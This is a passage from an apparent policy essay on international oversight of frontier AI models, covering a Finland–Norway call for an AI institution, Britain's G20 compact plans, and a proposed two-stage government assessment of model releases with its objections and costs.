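A new international institution could combine some of these roles. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement with 22 initial signatures, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, and ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

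The first signatories were the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Denmark, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), which also reports that the statement is not binding and contains no thresholds.

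Of the three tasks, convening states when a model reaches a set threshold would do the most to protect a future agreement. If the threshold had been completing a simulated attack on a company network without help, governments would have met in April, when UK AISI found that Mythos Preview could do this. Instead, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI addressed the Security Council in late September, a month after Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3.

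Someone would still have to discover that a model had crossed the line, and most developers near the frontier are American or Chinese. If neither government joins, the institution could test only what companies volunteer or put on sale. It would then learn of most crossings at release or later, after the developer had chosen between a restricted and an open release. Singapore's AI safety institute already develops testing tools, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, so the signatories have some technical capacity.

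Britain has a separate plan to work through the G20. Burnham told the General Assembly in September that Britain would put AI at the heart of its G20 presidency in 2027 and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). On 30 November he told the parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a compact on AI. His principles cover human control, transparency, independent verification of AI development and wide benefits. The week before, the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, had called for more international cooperation in testing new models, as Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports.

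The plan is confirmed, but according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, few people know what form the compact will take, and Burnham needs American and Chinese approval. Burnham will take over the presidency from Trump in Miami this month and will probably begin with private talks. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, in Manchester, and he has said the world can't wait that long.

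A promise to assess releases could fit into such a compact more easily than a limit on models. Each government would publish a short review of its own companies' most important releases, in a common format. Like an incident hotline, these reviews would neither reduce the leader's advantage nor hold back a follower. However, governments might write reviews with as little substance as the first arms control statements.

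### Objections

A useful assessment may need to draw on secrets, such as an unreleased model's hacking ability or a government's private view of a rival. A diplomatic assessor would meet the same reluctance to share information that METR met at Anthropic, but it would need less information. It could work from the kind of release, the date, the test results and the expected rivals, without learning how the company trained the model. If the assessment contains state secrets, a ministry could publish an unclassified version, as Congress eventually required for the arms control statements.

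Companies lobbied against a 90-day testing period and would resist an extra month just for diplomacy. A longer wait also does harm, as the June ban did when it took tools away from foreigners who were defending networks. A screening can avoid most of these problems by running alongside the 30 days of safety tests. It can begin before the final results are in, since the calendar of summits and the list of likely rivals are available earlier.

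Political pressure is harder to guard against. In 2026 the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company to receive that designation, and the two went to court. An administration in such a dispute could use an assessment to block a release by a company it dislikes, or tell the assessor to clear a company it favours. Asking every company the same published questions makes favouritism easier to see, and recording dissenting views also helps. The best protection is probably to give the assessor no power to block a release. It would send its findings to the company and the responsible minister, who would have to answer in writing within a set time. The American government has already shown that it can get a model withdrawn by other means.

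Publishing an assessment could also reveal a negotiating position. If Washington announced that a release would damage the prospects for a compute cap, Beijing would learn that Washington was considering one and might demand more in return for agreeing to it. An assessor can reduce this risk by examining the same list of possible agreements every time, from a hotline to a treaty with inspections, whether or not anyone is negotiating them. An assessment limited to current negotiations, as the Pentagon wanted in the 1970s, would reveal which agreements are under negotiation. A government can also withhold the full text until after the relevant summit.

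Finally, a state would be judging its own companies. Trump said at the signing of the accord that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", and an American official would find it awkward to report that an American victory had made a treaty less likely. Foreign governments would doubt a reassuring answer. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's pacing plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. The newspaper would probably say the same about an American assessment.

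Governments could assess each other's releases as well as their own. UK AISI and CAISSI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. Chinese institutes could publish assessments of an American model's effects, which outsiders could compare with the American ones. The two sides would disagree about motives, but if both identified the same new danger, or both expected the other side to copy the model within months, negotiators would have a point of agreement to start from.

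### A quick screening and a full review

Before release, an assessor can still change the outcome but has to guess what the effects will be. Some months later, the effects are much better known, but the model is already out. Assessments at the two stages therefore need different questions and different people.

| | Screening before release | Full review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| When | During the 30 days of safety testing | Begins about six months after release |
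| Main question | Could this kind of release close off an option that states may want later? | What changed, and would it have changed anyway? |
| Evidence | Release plan, test results, expected rivals, diplomatic calendar | Official statements, rival models, earlier forecasts |
| Who | Testing institute with a few diplomats | Legislative auditors or academics |
| Result | Confidential advice and a written reply | Published report |
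| Main weakness | Depends on guesses and on the company's honesty | Cannot undo the release |

Six months after a release is long enough to see the political reaction and the spread of the model's abilities. A review of Mythos Preview that closed in May would have missed the publication of GLM-5.3's weights in August and the US–China incident channel in September. After two years, fewer officials would remember what they had thought, and reviewers would have to separate the release's effects from those of many more releases.

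The work would be cheap. If there are 25 frontier releases a year, screening each one takes 40 hours, and five get a full review of 600 hours each, the total would be 4,000 hours a year, or a year's work for two to three people. ACDA spent more hours than that on a single set of impact statements. At $250,000 a person, the work would cost about $600,000 a year, or 4 per cent of CAISSI's budget.

A quick screening will raise many false alarms. Suppose two of the 25 releases really matter to a future agreement. If the screening flags 80 per cent of the releases that matter and 20 per cent of the others, it will flag about six, of which only one or two will matter. This is tolerable if a flag leads to a conversation with the company and perhaps a full review, but a flag would be a poor basis for a ban.

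Open-weight releases justify stricter treatment because nobody can recall published weights. For models near the frontier, there should be a minimum wait between launching the model and publishing its weights, so that the assessor can finish a fuller review using evidence from customers and foreign reactions. If the wait for Kimi K3 had been three months instead of eleven days, an assessor could have seen how other governments responded while Moonshot could still change its plans.
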